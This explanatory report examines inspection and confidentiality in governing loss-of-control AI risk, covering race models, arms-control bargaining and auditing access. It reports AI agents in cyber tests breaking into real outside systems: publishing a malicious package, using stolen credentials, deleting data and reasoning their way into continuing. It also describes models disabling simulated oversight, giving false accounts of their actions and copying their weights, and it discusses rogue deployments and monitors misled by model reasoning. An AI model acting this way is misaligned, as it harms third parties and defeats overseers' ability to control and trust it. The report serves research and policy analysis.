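# Inspection and Secrecy in Governing Autonomous Risks from Advanced AI

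## What inspection and confidentiality mean for AI systems that might act on their own

Autonomous risk, which much of the literature calls loss-of-control risk, is the risk that an AI system causes serious harm by acting outside human control. The concern is mainly with AI agents, which use a large trained model to plan and carry out long tasks, such as writing software or probing a network for weaknesses, without a person approving each step.

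Many proposals for managing the risk depend on inspection, meaning any arrangement in which an outsider examines a developer's or state's AI systems, records, staff or computers. Examples include a research group's two-day visit to a company and a treaty body's count of the chips in a data centre. The usual purpose is verification, which means checking, without relying on a party's word, that it keeps to an agreed rule.

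Developers and states want to keep secret much of the material that inspectors would need to see. Strategic confidentiality means withholding information about capabilities or safeguards because a rival, thief or attacker could use it. (Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from causing harm or being misused, such as a filter on its answers or a monitor on its actions.) The conflict with inspection is hard to avoid because access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to the inspector. This problem is known as the transparency-security trade-off.

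### Four break-ins during tests

Between July and September 2026, the American developer Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the first three. In each test, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by a partner had left the connection open.

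Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the system was real. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. A separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August had a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that incident had given Mythos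 5 internet access on purpose.

In July Anthropic judged the episodes closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that judgement. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, which they edited to make the real setting more obvious, and the model kept attacking until the evidence became unambiguous. They now attribute the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing. They found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The agents did real harm and went beyond what anyone had authorised, but they were far from being systems that people cannot recall.

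Anthropic staff discovered the fourth case in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Preparing for this outside review exposed a gap in the company's first search, which had relied on AI agents and covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the runs involved, which also had internet access. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

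### How strong the evidence is

Two broad reviews of the evidence appeared in 2026, and they use the term "loss of control" differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February, reserves it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Anthropic's incidents do not meet that definition. Such a scenario would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. The report finds early signs of the capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. In laboratory settings, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then produced false statements about what they had done. One model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights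 (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. But the agents of the time failed on longer tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Some experts cited in the report consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that the necessary capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

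The February report treated sustained autonomous operation as not yet feasible, but that assessment quickly became outdated. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. When a registration form that required an email address blocked Mythos 5, it tried several ways of paying for a phone number before it found a disposable email service that the registry had not blocked. The email requirement is the same kind of barrier as a cloud provider's identity check, though easier to get past.

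The second review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), grades the quality of 19 studies of eight properties that theorists consider necessary for loss of control. Three co-authors scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. One failing score made a study "speculative". Mostly cautionary scores made its finding "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on which way the finding pointed. Six properties were rated weakly plausible: agency, persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training but not the intention behind it). Autonomous replication was rated speculative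 because the only two studies disagree. Situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and whether it is being tested, was rated weakly implausible.

The two reviews disagree about situational awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues answer that a model may recognise a public benchmark simply because it memorised it, and they give most weight to a careful study in which models failed. Their verdict changes to "weakly plausible" under more lenient scoring, so it offers little reassurance.

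"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, and its corpus probably over-represents striking positive results, which attract more attention than null ones. It also relays a sceptical comparison with 1970s ape-language research, whose practitioners read too much into their subjects' behaviour. On the other hand, none of the 19 studies scored well on realism, and studies of the most dangerous properties may never do so, because no responsible researcher would let a model actually escape to find out.

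How intrusive an inspection can be justified depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, because the loss of secrecy is fairly certain and nobody can take back a secret once an outsider has seen it. Showing strangers a company's most valuable files would be hard to defend if loss of control were a fantasy, but even a rival's inspectors might be worth admitting if it were probable and irreversible. The present evidence falls between these extremes, and Uuk and colleagues conclude from it that regulators should invest in independent evaluation and incident reporting without dismissing the risk or diverting resources from better-documented ones.

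The public studies lack realism, and the records that could supply it, such as transcripts of agents at work inside AI companies, are mostly confidential. A rule that demanded strong proof before any intrusive inspection might therefore never be satisfied. Weak public evidence is a reason for inspections that gather better evidence, but a much poorer reason for standing access to everything.

### What there is to inspect, and who might look

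The weights are the most sensitive item, because anyone who copies them has the model. Training methods, or algorithmic secrets, are nearly as valuable and harder to protect, because people can memorize them. Training data can show what a model had the chance to learn, including dangerous knowledge and the tests used to evaluate it. Records of computer use show how many chips ran, when, and for what. An inspector might also read test results, the design of safeguards, and the reasoning that a model writes as it works. That reasoning is informative but can mislead. Anthropic found that new monitors that read it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's text led them to classify the environment as simulated.

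Internal deployment is easy to overlook because it happens inside the developer, which uses a model for its own work, often before or without releasing it publicly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that inspectors must examine it, along with governance records and staff, since a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and products.

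The effects of disclosure depend on who receives the information as well as what it contains. The public, a regulator, an external assessor (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims), a competitor and a rival state could each use the same information differently. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes how outside researchers can usually only send questions to a finished system and study its answers, while internal teams can examine the inside of the model and its training. Brundage and colleagues propose more levels of access. Only part of an auditing team would see some material, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version, with some information removed.

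Information given to one of these audiences can reach the others. An assessor's employee may later work for a competitor, and foreign governments can read a public report. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) that companies negotiating with outside evaluators worried about this movement of staff and discussed barring people placed at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

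### Reasons to withhold, reasons to look

Commercial advantage is the most familiar reason for secrecy, but what laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, as one person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. Another reason is to prevent theft and proliferation. This applies especially to weights, because a thief can run a stolen model anywhere without its maker's safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) extends this concern to a company's own auditors, whose access to weights or training pipelines could lead to catastrophic misuse or national security threats.

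An account of how a filter works can also teach people who would misuse a model how to get past it. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* (2026), an opinion column, accepts this reason for secrecy but insists on separating it from the wish to spare a company embarrassment. Finally, a rival state can infer from disclosures how capable a country's unreleased models are, or how much computing power the country has committed to them. This helps the rival decide whether to race, steal the models or attack.

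Different reasons for secrecy call for different protection. To guard against competitors, thieves and misusers, an assessor can usually publish the verdict and withhold the details. When the concern is a rival state, the verdict itself may need to stay secret, since "this model cannot do X" reveals something about capability. Contracts tend to lump these reasons together. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from one assessor on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or protection of intellectual property. A reader of the assessor's report could struggle to tell whether information was withheld because of a theft risk or a commercial preference. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no settled way to balance meaningful access against the risks of misuse, theft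 and disclosure.

Different reasons for inspection also call for different inspectors. Catching errors requires experts with time and access to raw material, but little publicity. Checking promises requires someone whose conclusions customers, insurers and voters will trust, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. To inform rules, officials must learn enough to set a threshold, which may require figures from several companies but no company's code.

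Deterring cheating is more demanding, because the inspector has to assume that the other side might lie. The two highest levels of assurance defined by Brundage and colleagues are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The top level would rule out significant deception by the company. Inspection can also guard against abuse of power. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system might undermine human control because somebody designed or instructed it to. If that person runs the company or the government, sending them a confidential report is useless.

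### One claim, worked through

Suppose a developer states that "this internal model could not sustain a rogue deployment". A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside four companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust. It sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond closely to the three conditions set out by Bengio and colleagues. These categories apply to the developer's claim as follows.

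| Evidence | What it would have to show | Secret it exposes | To whom exposure is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means: tests of hacking, self-copying and long unsupervised work, with safeguards off | The agents lack the skills to keep going | How capable an unreleased model is | Competitors, rival states |
| Means: experiments on the weights, such as retraining a copy | The agents did not underperform in those tests | The weights themselves | Thieves, competitors, rival states |
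| Motive: written reasoning and transcripts from internal work | The agents do not try to evade oversight in ordinary use | Code, research plans, training methods | Competitors |
| Opportunity: monitor designs and the share of staged attacks they miss | Staff would notice a rogue deployment in time | The monitors' blind spots | Attackers, and therefore the public |
| Opportunity: records of computer use and agents' permissions | No computers are available for agents to use unnoticed | The size and timing of training runs | Competitors, rival states |
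| Opportunity: shutdown procedures and staff interviews | Someone has the authority and the means to stop the agents | Poor management, if there is any | The public, at a cost to reputation |

The evidence in the last row is the easiest to reveal, but it also proves the least, because a good shutdown procedure doesn't help if nobody notices that anything needs shutting down.

A rogue deployment requires means, motive and opportunity, so a developer can defend its claim that none will occur by ruling out any one of them. Its choice determines which secrets it must expose. For a weak model, the developer can rule out means with tests showing that its agents lose track of long tasks, which reveal little of use to a rival. As agents improve, such tests stop working as a defence, and developers depend more on evidence that only a restricted audience can check. Ruling out motive is difficult when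 a model's written reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it, so developers have to rule out opportunity instead. This requires disclosing details of monitors and permissions, which are dangerous to publish but may be safe enough to show a small team on the premises.

Evidence on whether such arrangements can work comes from game-theory models, the record of arms-control inspections, and inspections at AI companies since 2025. It also comes from prototype tools for checking AI development without seeing its secrets, and from experiments on auditors' access and the secrecy of safeguards. The rest comes from the texts of laws and voluntary commitments, scenarios, war games and expert estimates.

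## Game-theory models of what happens when rivals see each other's capabilities

When an inspection works, rivals learn something about how capable the other side is. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built formal models of technology races to study whether this knowledge makes rivals more or less careful. In most of these models, players compete to build a powerful technology, can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and all lose if a disaster happens. The models differ on whether openness helps, mostly because they make different assumptions about how reliably the better performer wins and whether a player who learns something about a rival can still react.

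### When the best performer always wins

The oldest of these models also gives the most pessimistic results about openness. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The chance of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 builds a successful AI with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster otherwise.

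A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival succeeds. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, µ, determines how much ability matters relative to recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so cutting corners decides few races when µ is 10 and nearly all of them when µ is 0.1.

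Armstrong and colleagues solved for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own, under three assumptions about what the teams know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses the same safety level, weighing a slightly better chance of winning against extra risk in the races it would have won anyway. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams act safely while weak ones take risks. If everyone knows everything, the leader needs to consider only the runner-up. It sets its safety level at its lead divided by its enmity (or at 1, if the lead is large enough), because at that level the runner-up gains nothing by reducing safety to catch up.

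With two teams, enmity at 1 and µ at 2, the formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Where the danger comes from | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | Nowhere, since cutting corners does not pay | 0% |
| Its own capability | Races in which both teams are weak | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Races in which the teams are close | 42% |

Public knowledge looks even worse when capability matters more. At µ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% if capabilities are private and 9.7% if public, because two randomly drawn teams are close in capability far more often than they are both weak.

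Armstrong and colleagues concluded that danger rises with information, but by their own formulas public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. With both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private. Complete ignorance, in which teams don't know even their own capabilities, is always at least as safe as either, though no policy could bring it about. In 2013 complete ignorance seemed a fair description of AI research, since teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. Companies that train one large model after another know a good deal about their own abilities, so their choice is between private and public knowledge.

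### Letting luck into the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this structure but dropped the rule that the best performer always wins. Their players are two states building a dangerous military technology. Each state again has a capability x and a safety level s, and its performance k is x − s. Enmity works as before. The new element is a contest function, a formula that turns performance into a chance of winning:

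chance that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss, whatever the states do. If two equally capable states both take full precautions and one then halves its safety level, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% when m is 1, and to 95% when m is 6. Cutting safety therefore helps a state much more when everyone knows what works than when research depends on luck.

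As m grows without limit, the team with the slightest advantage is certain to win, which is the rule in *Racing to the Precipice*. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the leader's safety under public information then equals its lead divided by its enmity, capped at 1, as in that paper. *Racing to the Precipice* therefore analyses the most decisive race possible, and its warning about information need not hold for other races.

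Disclosure has two opposing effects in the more general model. If it reveals a wide gap, the laggard sees that cutting corners on safety would hardly help, the leader sees that it can be careful without losing its lead, and both take fewer risks. If it reveals that the states are level, each sees that a small sacrifice of safety could win the race, and both sacrifice some safety. Which effect is larger depends on m. In the paper's main numerical example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is less risky when m is below about 6 and riskier when m is above that.

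Decisiveness matters so much because close rivals respond to it most strongly. Once luck plays a part, a small cut in safety no longer guarantees winning a close race, so states that can see they are level quickly restore their precautions. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they expect to be behind. The winner's margin is comfortable on average, so a little luck barely changes incentives, and safety recovers slowly as the role of luck grows.

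The penalty for openness can be small even at high decisiveness. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe the limit of very high m, give a chance of disaster of about 49% for the same µ and enmity, whether capabilities are public or private. In this example, the penalty therefore appears at intermediate values of m and fades as m becomes very large.

Like the older model, the basic version also simplifies by assuming that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause one too, the states took fewer precautions, because each bore the full burden of its own caution but received only part of the benefit. That version fits autonomous risk better, since a model can escape control at a company in third place as well as at the leader.

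The paper also gives historical examples. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was close behind, and the country sped up a satellite programme that had been running late. The published stockpiles of nuclear powers show other states how far behind they are, and most of those states stay out of the race. In the late 1950s, by contrast, American officials privately overestimated the Soviet missile force and built missiles quickly to catch up. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons provoked no race. These cases fit the theory but provide little test of it, because each was chosen to illustrate one combination of openness and closeness. South Africa is also an awkward fit, since the superpowers that opposed its programme already had the bomb and had no reason to race it.

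The benefit of disclosure depends on laggards giving up, which people may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied human players in a simplified AI race. Players turned to unsafe development when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage, and one player's unsafe choice made the other more likely to follow. These findings come from exploratory analyses, and players who can still recover differ from the hopeless laggard in Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument. But a company a few months behind would resemble those players, and telling it that it is behind might make it more reckless.

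Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring it from how confident the racers are. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 American officials could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they began to favour speed over safety. AI companies that can predict what they will gain from more computing power are in a more decisive race than companies still searching for a method that works.

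On the other hand, customers can switch to a better model that arrives later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar contest function for commercial laboratories. In its main calibration, a one-year head start over two level rivals gives a laboratory only a moderate advantage, raising its chance of winning the market from a third to 55%. However, Gan chose the parameter behind this result to make the model reproduce an assumed pace of research, so the 55% is not a measurement.

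### Seeing a rival stop

The players in both of these models make a single, irreversible choice, but real companies can respond to news. A company that learns in March that a competitor has suspended a training run can suspend its own in April. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this kind of response and view openness much more favourably, with one important exception.

The model has two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, but the risk disappears once both have stopped. Beyond a certain point, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, they never go past that point, because a firm that stops there knows that its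 rival will notice and, no longer needing to keep up, will stop as well.

If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, the firm that stopped loses business in the meantime to a rival that is still improving, and the rival's progress can still cause the disaster. The paper's example measures each outcome as a multiple of the profit a firm currently earns per unit of time. Each firm gets 10 if both stop together and about 1.18 if both race until disaster, while a firm that stops without its rival ever finding out gets only 0.74. Stopping first is worthwhile if the average delay is below 15 units of time. With longer delays, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though equilibria in which both stop still exist.

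A tolerance of 15 units is very generous, because the risk in this example is high enough that disaster ends the race after one unit on average. News of a stop has only about a 6% chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping can still be worthwhile because both sides do so much better if they both stop than if the race ends in disaster. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the related argument that the worse states expect an uncontrolled race to superintelligence to be, the less reliable verification has to be. Both arguments depend on the players recognising the danger. A firm that thought the risk was slight would need news to travel much faster before it would stop first.

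Even with faster news, each firm has some incentive to delay stopping, because the last to stop ends up slightly ahead. The result is a short war of attrition in which the firms go past the safe stopping point. The overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay in news.

Fudenberg and Koh find an exception when each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, whatever it sees. Faster monitoring then reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, because a reasonable rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

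In one example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is reasonable at about 8%. If the average monitoring delay is above roughly 2.3 units, two reasonable firms can still agree to stop at the same moment. Between 2.3 and 0.56 units, waiting for proof is so attractive that every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56 units, stopping becomes possible again. Partial improvements in monitoring can therefore be worse than none, but only under extreme distrust. With the other parameters unchanged, the disastrous range disappears once firms put the chance of a reasonable rival above roughly 12%.

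### Progress hidden until release

A permanent stop is drastic, and companies usually talk about slowing down instead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research or institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at some hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time given that it has not happened yet. Existing technology stays dangerous even if development pauses.

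Each firm earns profits at a rate of e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A higher α makes a firm's own progress more profitable, and a higher β makes the rival's progress more harmful. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. "Pacing" means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed g, which keeps the risk at zero. If both can see each other's capabilities at once, the outcome depends on the hazard:

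- Below (1 − g)(α − β), either firm would do better by racing forever than by pacing forever, so lasting restraint from a level start is impossible.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, a firm would slow down for a while even against a rival that never did, so unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the current state of the race.

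These ranges are exact when the hazard is constant above the threshold. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, an average, which the paper calls the effective hazard, replaces the constant value.

Proposition 4 of the paper adds secrecy by assuming that a rival cannot see a firm's new model until the firm deploys it, after a lag L. A firm can therefore race for a time L before its rival finds out. In the middle range of hazards, each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with the other pacing too, and otherwise races. This threat of racing sustains pacing only if L is short enough.

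An example with illustrative values shows where the limit comes from. Let g = 0.5, α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and r = 0.3, with a constant hazard of 0.15 above the threshold. The middle range then runs from 0.1 to 0.2. If both firms pace, profits grow at 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.1 per unit of time and are discounted at 0.3. Pacing is therefore worth 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times the initial profit rate.

A firm that cheats earns more while its rival is unaware. Its own progress at full speed raises profits at a rate of 0.4, and the rival's slower progress takes away 0.1. The net growth of 0.3 exactly offsets discounting, so only the risk of disaster reduces the value of this period, which comes to (1 − e^(−0.15L)) / 0.15. Once the rival finds out, both firms race. Profits then grow at 0.2 against a discount rate of 0.3 and a hazard of 0.15, so the remaining race is worth 1 / 0.25 = 4, multiplied by e^(−0.15L)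 for the chance of getting that far. Together these give

value of cheating = 6.67 − 2.67e^(−0.15L)

With no detection lag, cheating is worth 4, less than the 5 from pacing. As the lag L grows, the value of cheating rises towards 6.67, passing 5 when L is about 3.13. By then the cheat leads by about 1.57 units of capability, which makes its later profits 37% higher than if the firms had raced side by side from the start. Once the rival detects the cheating, it can punish it by racing too, but the cheat keeps its lead because both firms are then at full speed.

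Lowering the hazard to 0.12 leaves the value of pacing at 5 but changes the value of cheating to 8.33 − 3.79e^(−0.12L). The longest lag at which restraint still holds drops to about 1.07, so reducing the hazard by a fifth cuts the tolerable lag by about two-thirds. Fear of disaster and fear of discovery both deter cheating, so when disaster is less likely, discovery has to come sooner to keep cheating unattractive. The same calculation for other hazards gives the following limits.

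| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None: even instant visibility is not enough |
| 0.12 | 1.07 |
| 0.15 | 3.13 |
| 0.18 | 7.07 |
| 0.20 or more | Any lag |

If a unit of time is a year, a hazard of 0.15 means a 14% chance of disaster in each year above the threshold, and restraint holds even if firms can hide their progress for about three years. At a hazard of 0.12, or 11% a year, it holds only if they reveal their progress within about 13 months. Transparency helps only in the middle of the range. Firms race even in full view of each other if racing seems safe enough, and they hold back without checking on each other if it seems dangerous enough. Greater confidence in safety, whether or not it is justified, can therefore lead firms to abandon restraint at a level of secrecy that was previously harmless.

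Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by using embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company and have continuing access. In their model, a rival needs to learn only whether the other firm has kept to the agreed pace. A trustworthy yes or no would support the same threat as a full account of the firm's capabilities while revealing much less.

Fudenberg and Koh's model differs most from *Racing to the Precipice* when two firms are level and can see each other's capabilities. In *Racing to the Precipice*, this is the most dangerous situation possible, because each team chooses once and the smallest advantage wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can be stable, because neither firm can pull ahead for long before the other responds. Which model applies depends on whether rivals will have time to act on what they see. An inspection just before a final, decisive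 training run would be closer to *Racing to the Precipice*, while regular reports over several years would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Visibility does not guarantee restraint even in the favourable cases. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag (Proposition 4), so two firms that expect each other to race will both race. In the model, only deployed technology carries risk, but AI models have broken into outside systems before release, and METR's assessment concerned rogue deployments inside companies. If hidden AI models are dangerous too, a firm that races in secret faces the risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive, but its rivals and the public also face a danger they cannot see.

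### How far the assumptions hold

Models like these can disprove general claims, since one consistent counterexample is enough to refute the idea that openness always eases a race, or that it always intensifies one. They also show which quantities determine the effect of openness, such as decisiveness and how long progress stays hidden. They cannot supply those quantities for AI, and where racing and restraint are both equilibria, the mathematics alone does not predict which will occur. Advice based on them is also only as reliable as several assumptions that make the problem solvable.

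Pacing requires both firms to know the safety threshold, which nobody can yet specify for AI. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) considers groups that avoid a shared loss only if enough members cooperate. When members are uncertain how many are enough, they have no clear target to coordinate around. The paper cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which cooperation depended on whether this uncertainty fell below a critical range. Disagreement about the hazard could also undermine cooperation. In the worked example, a firm that put the hazard at 0.09 would race no matter how fast its rival could respond. Inspection might therefore help by giving rivals a common estimate of the danger, a benefit the models leave out.

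Some results also depend on the assumption of two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the symmetric two-player race standard in economics and says its main result holds with more players. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams increase the danger when capabilities are public and can reduce it when they are private and µ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be weak.

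In Gan's calibrated model, laboratories devote a larger share of their computing power to research on new capabilities as competitors are added. The share is 11% with two laboratories, 50% with three, and 95%, the model's maximum, with four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. The figures for three laboratories are scenario inputs, so only the direction of change is informative. Even the direction depends on how risk is divided. If each laboratory adds a fixed amount of risk, more competitors can lead each one to do less research, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

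An agreement among more firms also requires more monitoring. In *Racing to Ruin*, the argument for stopping when firms can see each other's actions instantly extends to any number of firms, because each one knows that all the others will see it stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove the result about hidden progress only for two firms. With ten firms, an agreement would need reliable information about all of them, and one firm racing in secret could build a lead over the rest.

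All these models treat whatever a player learns about a rival as true, but rivals can mislead each other, as happened in the missile race of the late 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that competition was pointless. American officials believed they were behind and built more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up, but the players in their model cannot choose whether to disclose, exaggerate or spy. An AI developer that had promised to go slowly would instead be tempted to make its systems look weaker than they are.

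Accurate information about capabilities also leaves intentions uncertain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that might use powerful AI to violate another's sovereignty. Only the first state knows whether it would. The other may attack first out of fear, so a peaceful state has a reason to prove its restraint before it gains the advantage. Its rival could not tell from chip counts and test results whether it is peaceful, and a report of rapid progress could make the rival more afraid.

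The assumption most relevant to secrecy is that disclosure shows a rival's progress without helping anyone catch up. Real inspections might also help rivals catch up. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors who count chips in a data centre could also learn about its hardware, its security systems and their vulnerabilities.

Complete sharing of technology could slow a race among companies. When every laboratory in Gan's model publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead, and each bears all the extra risk its research creates. Research then falls from 50% of computing power to 0.06%, the level the laboratories would choose if they set a common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, which restores part of the incentive to race. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

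When the rivals are states, a leak can shorten the time available to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower at first gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, a share implied by the model rather than measured. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. After two years of an agreed pause in which computing power keeps growing, it would need only 5.74 months, because a country that breaks the agreement can advance faster. In the main example, the agreement can last only 18.9 months before adequate monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to the two countries.

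An inspection that also spread the leader's methods would bring that date forward. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the damage that disclosure does to security. That damage is the central problem in Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model of arms control.

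## Arms-control inspections and the secrets they exposed

Two hostile states could often save money and reduce danger by agreeing not to arm, yet few such agreements exist. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the transparency-security trade-off, since what inspectors learn could help their own side in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like. A workable agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping its word.

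### When a deal is possible

Coe and Vaynman turn this argument into a bargaining model. One state might arm, and the other, the monitor, might respond by going to war or by arming too. In each period they divide something worth 1. A payoff one period away is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now, so the present and all later periods are together worth 1/(1 − δ). An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone finds out at once. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ.

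The two can make a deal without inspections, relying on satellites, spies and newspapers, if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had its new weapons, and P is what it would get if the deal collapsed before then. The left side is the deterrent. S is the surplus, or what both parties save by having a deal. The monitor can use it to reward restraint, and withdraws the reward when it discovers cheating, either because the attempt succeeded (λ) or because it failed and left traces (τ(1 − λ)).

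For example, suppose δ is 0.9, so that there is 10 to share. Without a deal, conflict is worth 5 to the monitor and 3 to the other state, so S is 2. Arming costs the other state 0.18 and works one time in five, in which case conflict would be worth 8 to it. The temptation to arm is then 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 3) − 0.18 = 0.72. The deterrent is 0.36 + 1.44τ, where τ is the share of failed attempts that are caught, and it reaches 0.72 when τ is 25%. If satellites and spies would catch only 10% of failed attempts, the two states need inspections to catch the rest of that 25%.

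Inspections raise τ, but they may also improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict. The first condition still applies, except that a cheat who is caught may now face a better-informed opponent, which lowers P and changes S. There is also a second condition:

1 + δM + δ[λW + (1 − λ)P₀] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is what the monitor could expect from a conflict if it used everything it had learned from the inspections. The terms after it are what the other state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, where P₀ is the value of having neither a deal nor inspectors. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states divide before either can break away. If the left side is larger than the total available, no division can keep both states in the deal.

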